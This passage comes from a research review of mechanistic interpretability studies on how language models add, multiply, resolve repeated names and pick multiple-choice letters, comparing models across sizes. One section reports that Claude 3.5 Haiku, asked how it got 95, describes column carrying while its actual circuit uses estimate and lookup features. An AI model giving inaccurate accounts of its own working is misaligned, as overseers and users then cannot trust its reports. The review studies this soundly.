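Such dials could be built from neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. Suppose a neuron's input follows the period-100 dial and peaks at 42, and the neuron is active only when its input exceeds 80 per cent of the peak. It will respond to results from 32 to 52, which Nikankin and colleagues would label a range rule. A neuron on the period-10 dial that peaks at 2, with a threshold of 90 per cent, responds only to results that end in 2. With enough neurons that peak at different points around each dial, the network is both a patchwork of rules and a set of dials.

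The best evidence for this comes from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model added 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converted 14 into February. It did this even though it represents the months on a circle and could have gone half-way round to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Transfers of this kind gave either the predicted number or exactly 100 more in over 60 per cent of cases.

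The addition took place in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that the model used for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The neurons formed separate groups, one for each period. Those in the period-10 group responded in a wave that repeated each time the result increased by 10, and they wrote their output to the period-10 dial. In this layer, then, neurons that look like remainder rules help set a dial. The model also reuses one mechanism in several contexts, as it would if consolidation had occurred, but a study of a single model cannot show whether this reuse is related to size.

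However, the match is incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by turning the dials alone, but only after amplifying the signal tenfold, so other information probably affects the answers too. Some rules from the previous section, such as those for results divisible by 8 and for two equal numbers, also don't obviously correspond to dials with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

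The two readings overlap so much that specialists sort the evidence inconsistently. In its review of earlier work, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the Clock account as evidence for algorithms, but lists a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found similar waves in number representations, as evidence for heuristics.

### Where the predictions differ

Under the Clock account, numbers should have a regular order inside the model, so a formula fitted to some of them should also give the positions of the rest. The patching control with unseen numbers confirmed this, and the circular pattern in Du and colleagues' digit swaps also supports it. A patchwork of separate rules could have the same order but wouldn't require it.

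If the Clock account is right, subtraction should use the same mechanism as addition, with the rotations reversed. The helix fits "a − 23" even better than it fits addition, but Nikankin and colleagues found limited overlap between the neurons for the two operations, which is evidence against a shared mechanism.

Their strongest result is that switching off a rule mainly harms the problems it covers. This is consistent with both accounts, because if each neuron covers one part of a dial, removing it should also harm the answers in that part most.

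The mistakes do not settle the question either. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 46 per cent were exactly 10 too low and 28 per cent were 10 too high. A correct period-10 dial and a slightly inaccurate period-100 dial would produce these mistakes, but so would reliable rules for last digits combined with vague rules for ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out a failure to carry, because answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They attribute the mistakes to the fourth step, in which numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high scores.

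None of these experiments distinguishes between the two accounts. Researchers would need to find out whether the third step uses one operation to combine every pair of numbers or different neurons for different pairs. Testing sums beyond the familiar range would also help, but GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers below that.

Scale also doesn't explain the disagreement. All three models in the Clock study have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, and the patchwork study covered two of them and a close relative of the third. The two teams describe much the same networks in different terms, so their results don't show that small models use rules and large ones use an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms, but did not test this.

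### The same dials in other models

Later work shows that the waves are very common. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the input vectors of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest wave frequencies for numbers were the same in every model, which was not true of randomly chosen tokens. The models varied in size, but the researchers did not set out to measure its effect.

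Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, simple probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. The smallest model already represents numbers this way, so larger models have little room to improve. This result concerns how models represent the numbers they are given, and small and large models could still add them by different methods.

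Fu and colleagues also show that the waves alone are weak evidence. The same peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in how often each number occurs in ordinary text. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, but a probe predicted the last digit from the LSTM's number vectors no better than chance. The case for the Clock algorithm therefore depends on the patching results, which test what the model uses.

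Models also vary in how much they rely on the waves. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found the directions in each model's activations that control the answer to a sum, then changed only the 11 that best matched the waves. In Llama 3.1 8B this had 84 per cent of the effect of changing all the directions, but in Gemma 4 12B it had only 23 per cent. Gemma is the larger model, but it also comes from a different family, processes images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time, so the difference may not be due to size.

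### Carrying as rounding

Models that write one digit at a time start with the leftmost, so they have to work out what to carry before they have written the columns to the right. GPT-J and Llama avoid this problem on short sums. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B works out the carries when it adds three 10-digit numbers.

They illustrate the idea with 123 + 392 + 136. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the units column to 11. Seen from the hundreds column, the columns to the right are worth 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole part of this number, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6 (the full answer is 651). Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the 1.51 as a continuous quantity, with some random noise, and then rounds it down. If δ is the part after the decimal point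 and σ is the typical size of the noise, then

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. They estimated σ at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B. With a value of 1.51, an error is then almost impossible. With 1.98, the noise pushes the estimate past 2 about a third of the time, and the digit comes out one too high.

The model's mistakes followed this pattern quite well (R² = 0.80), with many errors near whole numbers and few halfway between them. Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations toward a higher or lower carry. This changed the digit, and borderline cases needed a smaller push than clear ones.

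This account does not clearly fit either a heuristic or an algorithm. The model appears to follow the outline of column addition, with column sums and a carry, but it treats the carry as an imprecise quantity. The researchers did not locate the full circuit, so the estimate could still come from many small rules. They also found that 0 and 9 lie far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, whereas a clock face would put them side by side.

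Wen and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3-8B and found the same pattern of errors, with σ again about 0.05. They infer that this larger model is more precise, because they gave it longer numbers, with 12 digits, and longer numbers tend to increase the noise. The two models were tested on different sums, so this is not a fair comparison of sizes. If the inference is right, the larger model uses the same method but adds more accurately because it rounds with less noise.

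## Addition in Claude and in models that write out their working

The arithmetic studies discussed so far used open models, whose activations any researcher can examine. Usually only the company that trained a commercial model can look inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Anthropic released this lightweight commercial model in October 2024 and has not published its number of parameters.

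The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features, then traced how those features affect one another and the answer on a single prompt. The resulting diagram describes the transcoder rather than the model itself, so they checked it by changing the same features in the model. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only the successful cases.

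### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to answer the prompt "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

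The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate only has to be right to within 5, and the model doesn't need a separate carrying step. In the Clock account, the computation is split in a similar way between the period-10 and period-100 dials.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The model does use two paths, but the diagram simplifies how they work.

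The combination features work like entries in a lookup table, and the network needs them for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up signals from the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both make 5. The same four signals also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must pass the threshold too, and the feature would respond to a sum that isn't 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step with narrower features. A larger network whose features add their inputs in the same way would need such a step too.

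The method may partly explain why the diagram looks more like a patchwork than a set of dials. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that replicated and extended the work, warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in the activations but not their arrangement, so a helix could show up as separate lookup features. They also point out that each diagram covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

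Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors also asked the model to add 36 and 59, answering in one word, and then to explain how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1. The diagram for this prompt contained the same estimate and lookup features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about what happens in the forward pass.

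### The same lookup in tables and citations

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements with periods of 38 or 39 minutes. One period starts at minute 6, and the model predicts that it ends at minute 45. Another text is a table of business costs that rise by $8,970 a month, where the entry after $26,880 begins with 35.

The third case is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Lindsey and colleagues found that five features from the simple addition problems were also active here, together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence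 that the model uses the lookup to predict years in citations.

The result of a lookup can also serve as an intermediate step. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but other features detect that the expression continues with a multiplication. These activate later features that use 9 as an input, so the model gives 27. The model does something similar when it recalls which state a city is in and then names that state's capital.

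The feature for 6 and 9 has a wide range of uses, but it covers only two of the 100 possible pairs of last digits (6 and 9, or 9 and 6). A complete table would need 55 such entries, even if each entry covered both orders. People who add in columns rely on the same table, so the lookups alone don't make the method a patchwork of separate rules. Column addition differs from the model's method in its carrying step, which it repeats for numbers of any length.

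Of the three signs of consolidation, this circuit clearly shows reuse. It doesn't show greater coverage, because each lookup still handles a single combination, and sums of two-digit numbers can't test reach. It is also unclear whether the reuse depends on model size. Anthropic's researchers found the same structure for addition in a smaller, 18-layer model, although the patterns were clearer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A better test would compare how many contexts each model uses its lookups in. It is also unknown what makes the model add and how it selects the numbers. A general mechanism could do this in every context, or each context could have its own rule.

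### Sums of up to 100 digits

Outsiders can test how well commercial models add by giving them longer and longer numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave seven model configurations 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the instruction "Write just the answer." They accepted a response if any number in it was the right answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy still fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. At 20 digits, most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes.

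Most of the mistakes were misalignment errors or close carry errors. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the model shifts the first number one place to the left, its answer begins 5,679. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, a model that answers 11 + 19 with a number in the twenties has missed the carry from the units column.

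| Model | Errors of these two kinds (per cent) | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9 | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9 | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Misalignment depends partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining digits in a shorter group at the end, and it was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places. Models that read single digits most often shifted numbers by one place, but they made more misalignment errors overall.

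Bie and colleagues compared the close carry errors with a simple formula. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with the same independent probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of columns produce a borderline carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. At an error rate of 2 per cent per carry, the model would get 74 per cent of such sums right. The formula often described the position of the first carry error well, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models did better on the last borderline carry than the formula predicts.

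A fall in accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm, since a person who adds in columns and occasionally slips will also make more mistakes on longer sums. The position of the mistakes is more informative. A procedure that works from right to left and passes an exact 0 or 1 to the next column should be as accurate on column totals of 9 and 10 as on totals of 4 or 15. A noisy estimate of the carry, like the one Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B, would cause errors at totals of 9 and 10, because the true value there lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Bie and colleagues also cite an explanation from Baeumel and colleagues' work on smaller models, that the models' lookahead is too short to anticipate a chain of carries. Bie and colleagues did not examine activations, so they can't tell which explanation is right for the commercial models.

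It is also uncertain how the models reached their answers. Only one, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a tool. It usually wrote a short Python script, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or miscopying the result. The instruction asked for the answer alone, but some models may have worked in hidden text first. Bie and colleagues call them "frontier reasoning models" and don't give the settings for how much they reason before answering. Even without hidden text, a 60-digit answer takes at least 20 forward passes in a model with three-digit tokens, and each pass can use the digits already written. The results therefore describe whole systems and can't be compared directly with single-pass circuits.

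Bie and colleagues report that bigger models generally did better, but conclude that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The models also differ in training and in how they read numbers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Ni's 2026 survey of earlier work, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, similarly concludes that scale seems to modestly improve how models represent numbers, but that their ability to carry out procedures often levels off without changes to architecture or training data.

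All the models in *AI-rithmetic* now have successors, and the available results on newer models mostly concern multiplication, where the effect of written reasoning is easier to see. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.5 among others, most models solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but frontier models cannot do five-digit ones unless they write out their working. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50 per cent on multiplications of up to eight digits, which is hard to reconcile with the five-digit limit unless those models wrote out some of their working. Smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits, and all models failed at 15. *Beyond Accuracy* also found that models handled long additions much better than long multiplications, as one would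 expect, since addition takes fewer steps.

### What happens beyond the training range

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested addition in models for which they knew the length of the longest sums in training, something outsiders can't know for commercial models. The models' accuracy was almost perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. Changing the training data, the number format or the architecture often changed the length at which accuracy collapsed, but did not prevent the collapse.

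They argue that a model which had learned the rule for addition should get gradually worse on longer numbers, as memory or precision runs out, instead of failing suddenly. On this view, the gradual decline of the commercial models in *AI-rithmetic* looks more like the result of a learned rule than the sudden failure in these experiments does. But the decline could also be gradual because those models' training data included longer sums.

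Barman and colleagues also raise a philosophical objection to any test of this kind, taken from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Examples with larger numbers could rule out this version of quus, but not one with a higher cutoff. Because the argument is about answers, it is also a reason to look at mechanisms, although a circuit that researchers have traced on short sums doesn't show what the model does on long ones either.

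### Multiplication errors in small models

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested whether Wen and colleagues' account of carrying extends to multiplication, and found that it does not. They gave five open models with up to about 3 billion parameters 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit multiplications to three-digit by four-digit ones, and had them fill in the answer directly. For two-digit multiplications by Qwen3.5-2B, the account's formula predicted the errors worse than a constant prediction would (R² = −1.74). This may be because carries are larger and more variable in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, for instance, the tens column produces a carry of 17, while a column in a sum of three numbers never produces a carry of more than 2.

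When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7 per cent of cases, against 44.4 per cent expected by chance. It might write 4 or 8 instead of 6, but rarely 5 or 7. A model that represents numbers on dials would make such mistakes if its period-2 dial were more reliable than its period-10 dial, though Bolton and colleagues have not yet tested this inside the model. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most wrong digits were instead off by one.

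When the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got a tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 69.5 per cent of the time, a weaker pattern than in the larger model. But the smaller model solved more problems, 60.8 per cent compared with 56.4. If the pattern does reflect a more regular internal representation, that didn't make the larger model more accurate here. Llama and Gemma models of similar size didn't show the pattern, but they solved fewer than 30 per cent of the problems and may often have been guessing.

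### Algorithms in text

Models that write out their working can use a procedure their forward pass doesn't contain. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a man who can only add single digits and keep track of a carry. With enough paper, he can multiply numbers of any length by repeatedly applying the same small rule and writing down each result. Similarly, when a language model writes a chain of thought, its parameters stay the same, but the text it can read grows with every step.

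A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that answers immediately must compute each digit within those layers. In a chain of thought, it can work one step at a time and start with the units instead of the leftmost digit. Each line requires only a small sum, such as 6 + 9, which a lookup can supply. The carry also becomes exact, because the next step reads the token "1" instead of relying on an internal estimate such as 0.98. The text as a whole can therefore follow an algorithm even if heuristics produce every line.

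Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying after it had answered 95, so the description could not have influenced the answer. If the description had come first, it could have been part of the method, but it could also have had no effect on the answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether written carries affect the answer in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. It compared the model after three successive stages of training, which used example answers, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The test problems were two-, four- and six-digit sums.

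Only the final version gained significantly from writing out its reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points, although its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. A clearer difference appeared when Dalton gave each version the chains of thought that the others had written. All three did better with chains from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same chain. The last stage of training seems to have improved the chains the model writes more than its ability to use them. But some chains may contain the answer, so the model reading them only has to copy it.

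Dalton then stopped the model from attending to parts of its reasoning. Hiding a single line that used a carry did little more harm than hiding a random line, perhaps because the line before it usually stated the carry too. When he hid both lines, the final version changed the digit in that column more often than when he hid a random pair. This suggests that the model partly relies on the written carry. The evidence is inconclusive because hiding the two lines also affected other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing.

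Probes could read the carries inside the network about equally well in the first and final versions, but Dalton could rarely use this information to control the answer. He tried to swap a carry of 0 for a carry of 1, or the reverse, which should have changed only one digit. The more successful of two methods had this effect in 12.5 per cent of 64 cases in the final version and 1.6 per cent in the first. The other method, activation patching, never did. The model may spread the carry over many components, it may not use a separate carry at all, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

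All three versions have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the better chains. Larger commercial models usually differ from smaller ones in their later training as well as in size. If a larger model adds long numbers more reliably, it may have learned to write better working while its forward pass still relies on the same kinds of lookups and estimates.

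## Names, dates and answer letters: from Pythia to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla

In the arithmetic circuits, MLPs do most of the computation, and thousands of neurons contribute to a single answer. Some language tasks depend mainly on attention heads instead. The mechanisms for these tasks are easier to follow because researchers can see which earlier words a head attends to.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one of these mechanisms in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters and 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

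### Removing the repeated name

An attention head computes a query at its current position and a key at every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that position. In GPT-2 small, three groups of heads work in sequence:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads copy this record from the second "John" (the S stands for subject). They add it to the queries of the next group, whose queries then match "John" less well.
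3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of that name.

Induction heads also perform the first step, detecting that "John" has occurred before. They do this using the output of heads that copy each word's identity to the word after it.

The procedure does not depend on the names Mary and John, since the name-mover heads copied nearly any name the researchers tried. The first step mainly records where the earlier name was, not which name it was. When Wang and colleagues patched in first-step activations from sentences that gave a different position, the gap between the two names' scores shrank almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Activations from sentences with another repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

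The circuit is an algorithm in the sense that one sequence of steps gives the right answer for a class of sentences, including ones with names and places the model may never have seen together. But the class is narrow, because English grammar requires the name of someone other than the giver, while the circuit removes whichever name occurs twice. These rules agree only if the other name occurs once. If "Mary had a good day" comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, both names occur twice. On such passages, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. By Sasaki and colleagues' strict definition, these exceptions make the name circuit a heuristic for grammar.

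The account is also incomplete. The circuit's 26 heads reproduce 87 per cent of the gap between the two names' scores, but Wang and colleagues found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the full model must also use components outside the circuit. They did not study what the MLPs contribute, although the model needs them to do the task.

### Choosing a later year

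GPT-2 small also completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible pair of digits. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured this with

probability difference = P(33 to 99) − P(00 to 32)

where each term is the total probability of the years in that range. The model scored 82 per cent on average over many starting years.

Seven attention heads in the middle and later layers carry the starting year to the final position, and the last four MLPs then raise the scores of later years. Hanna and colleagues found that none of the 3,072 neurons in one of these MLPs could compare two years on its own. The MLP is instead a patchwork of heuristics, in which each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers others, depending on the starting year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough cutoff at the starting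 year, and adding more neurons sharpened the cutoff. The years also lay in numerical order in the model's activations, as in the addition studies, but removing this order had little effect.

GPT-2 small used almost the same circuit in several contexts, including "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". It also used the circuit for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicted years after 1732. But for "1732 is smaller than 17", it used other components and repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorization and generalization, and note that the MLPs could be looking up stored lists of later years.

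So one small model contains both a short procedure for names and a patchwork of heuristics for years. Reuse in new contexts doesn't distinguish the two, because the model reuses both.

### The same tasks across the Pythia family

Tigges and colleagues compared model sizes on both tasks and added two others. In one, models choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't". In the other, they choose "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". The researchers measured performance in Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those up to 2.8 billion.

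To find a circuit, they treated the model as a network of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs. For each connection, they estimated how much performance would change if it carried activations from a contrasting prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that passed their 80 per cent threshold, considering only sets with up to 5 per cent of all connections.

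A circuit that meets the threshold probably contains most of the mechanism, but up to a fifth of the performance may come from outside the circuit. A second mechanism that the model uses only occasionally could therefore go unnoticed.

The models learned the tasks at similar points in training. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion, less than 3 per cent of the way through the 300 billion training tokens. Larger models did not always learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the name task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the one with 160 million. All but the smallest model ended up performing about equally well.

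Individual attention heads changed roles long after a model had learned a task. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over that role, and performance stayed the same.

Tigges and colleagues then asked whether the procedure had changed along with the heads. They first worked out the circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M by hand. Then, for each of the three steps, they calculated

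share = effect of the expected heads / effect of all heads that feed into that step

For the second step, for example, they ablated the S-inhibition heads and measured how much this changed the answer through the name movers. They divided this change by the effect of ablating every head that feeds into the name movers. A share near 100 per cent means the expected heads account for nearly all of the step.

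They calculated these shares at many points in training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task.) Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. Nikankin and colleagues also found a stable kind of mechanism when they followed arithmetic through the training of Pythia-6.9B, but it was a patchwork of heuristics.

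Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit and relied on induction heads, while larger models had both. All the models also used copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that has already appeared and is likely to come next. In Pythia these heads helped by lowering the score of the repeated name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small lowered the score of the correct one.

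This is good evidence that models across a 17-fold range of sizes use a broadly similar procedure for the name task. The smallest model that could do the task already had the procedure, so no switch from heuristics to an algorithm occurred within that range. But where the share is 50 per cent, heads of unknown function do the other half of the step. The researchers were also looking for types of heads they already knew, so a new method in a larger model would have shown up only as a lower share.

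The evidence is weaker for the other three tasks. Tigges and colleagues confirmed that the circuits had familiar components but did not compare the procedures step by step. They also treated each MLP as a single unit, so the circuit could look the same even if a larger Pythia model compared years with a few general neurons instead of many narrow ones.

Circuits grew with model size. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for names and verbs, 0.9 for years and 0.6 for pronouns. Larger models tended to use more heads of the same kind rather than new kinds. The rising number of components makes this hard to describe as consolidation, but it isn't a growing collection of different rules either. Larger models also have more heads available, with 384 in Pythia-1.4B compared with 144 in Pythia-160M.

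Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, because there is no circuit to study in a model that fails. Their comparison therefore excludes any procedure that appears only at a larger scale. They think it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends.

### Do other model families find names the same way?

All Pythia models share a design and training data. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, instead held size roughly constant and compared families. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token. Xu grouped heads by the words they attend to, then ablated one group at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points:

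| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. If one researcher had studied a small Pythia model and another a large OLMo model, they could easily have attributed this difference to size.

The three procedures may still be more alike than the table suggests. Backup heads can hide a group's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the gap between the names' scores fell by only 5 per cent. Xu's S-inhibition group also contains any head that attends strongly from the last word to the repeated name, which probably includes copy-suppression heads. Pythia's loss of 82 points could partly reflect general damage, because previous-token heads are useful for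 much more than names.

Xu also reports a puzzlingly low baseline for GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name in only 57 per cent of sentences. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. Different prompts and scoring might explain some of the gap, but it is still a reason to treat Xu's other figures with caution.

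Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads must be ablated to destroy 80 per cent of performance on the name task. The count was five in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, two in the one with 1.4 billion and three in the one with 6.9 billion. It was one in all three Qwen2.5 models, which had 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Venkatesh attributes the Qwen2.5 result to grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values, so one ablation can disrupt many heads.

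These counts are consistent with the finding that larger Pythia models have larger circuits, because removing two heads may be enough to break a circuit that needs dozens to work. The counts also don't show what procedure the heads carry out. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, where damage can disrupt everything that follows, whereas the head ablated in the control experiment was in a middle layer. The Qwen and Pythia models also differ in their training data, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

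### How Chinchilla picks an answer letter

Google DeepMind's small Chinchilla models lacked a skill used in answering multiple-choice questions. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the Chinchilla family on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options labelled A to D, where random guessing scores 25 per cent on average. They scored each model in two ways, by the letter it chose and by the option text to which it assigned the highest probability.

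| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 26 | 32 |
| 70 billion | 68 | 65 |

The 7-billion-parameter model had some of the knowledge but could not connect it to a letter. To confirm this, the researchers asked the models which of four options was the same as a given word fragment, a task that required none of that knowledge. The smaller models still guessed among the four letters, and only the largest did better than chance.

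Lieberum and colleagues think this skill appeared only in the larger model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is hard for a network to learn. If so, a smaller model that saw more such questions might acquire it. The comparison also can't show that an algorithm replaced heuristics, because the smaller models had no working mechanism to replace.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers looked for components that directly raise the score of the right letter. Of more than 5,000 components, 45 (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from another question, the model mostly gave that question's answer.

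Suppose that option B is right. The mechanism appears to work as follows:

1. At the end of the prompt, content-gatherer heads attend to the last words of option B and bring information about it to the final position.
2. Correct-letter heads turn this information into a query that matches the key at the label "B".
3. They copy the identity of that label and raise the score of B.

The first step rests on a preliminary analysis, and the researchers did not investigate how the model works out that option B is true. They studied the second step in much more detail. A head's attention depends on the dot product of a query q and a key k. If each is split into its average (q₀, k₀) and its deviation from that average (q′, k′), then

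q · k = q₀ · k₀ + q′ · k₀ + q₀ · k′ + q′ · k′

Only the last term carried much information about which letter was right. Three dimensions were enough to represent the deviations. In one head that the researchers plotted, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner of the right answer. Reducing the queries and keys to these three dimensions did not worsen the heads' performance on ordinary questions.

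Other components were much narrower. Single-letter heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and most of the 13 MLPs strongly supported only one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that general and non-general components together produce the model's performance. A large model can therefore acquire a fairly general mechanism and still use narrow ones.

Later studies give some support to separating the choice of an option from the naming of its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers, after which a small set of heads raised that letter's score. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) found heads that identify the right option by matching a query to the key at the end of each option's text. The "decision heads" in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also attend mainly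 to the options' text, so they resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct-letter heads. The tetrahedron did not reappear in these decision heads, but they do a different job, so this is not a failed replication.

### When the labels change

The three dimensions might represent a label's place in a list, such as "second item", or just the letter itself, such as B. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts. They used the three dimensions they had found with ordinary questions to transfer the heads' attention from one question to another, and measured how much the answer changed with it.

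Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between options made little difference, but with random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the transfer recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the log-probability of the right letter. With the labels 1 to 4, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions therefore represent something about list position, but this does not fully explain how the heads work.

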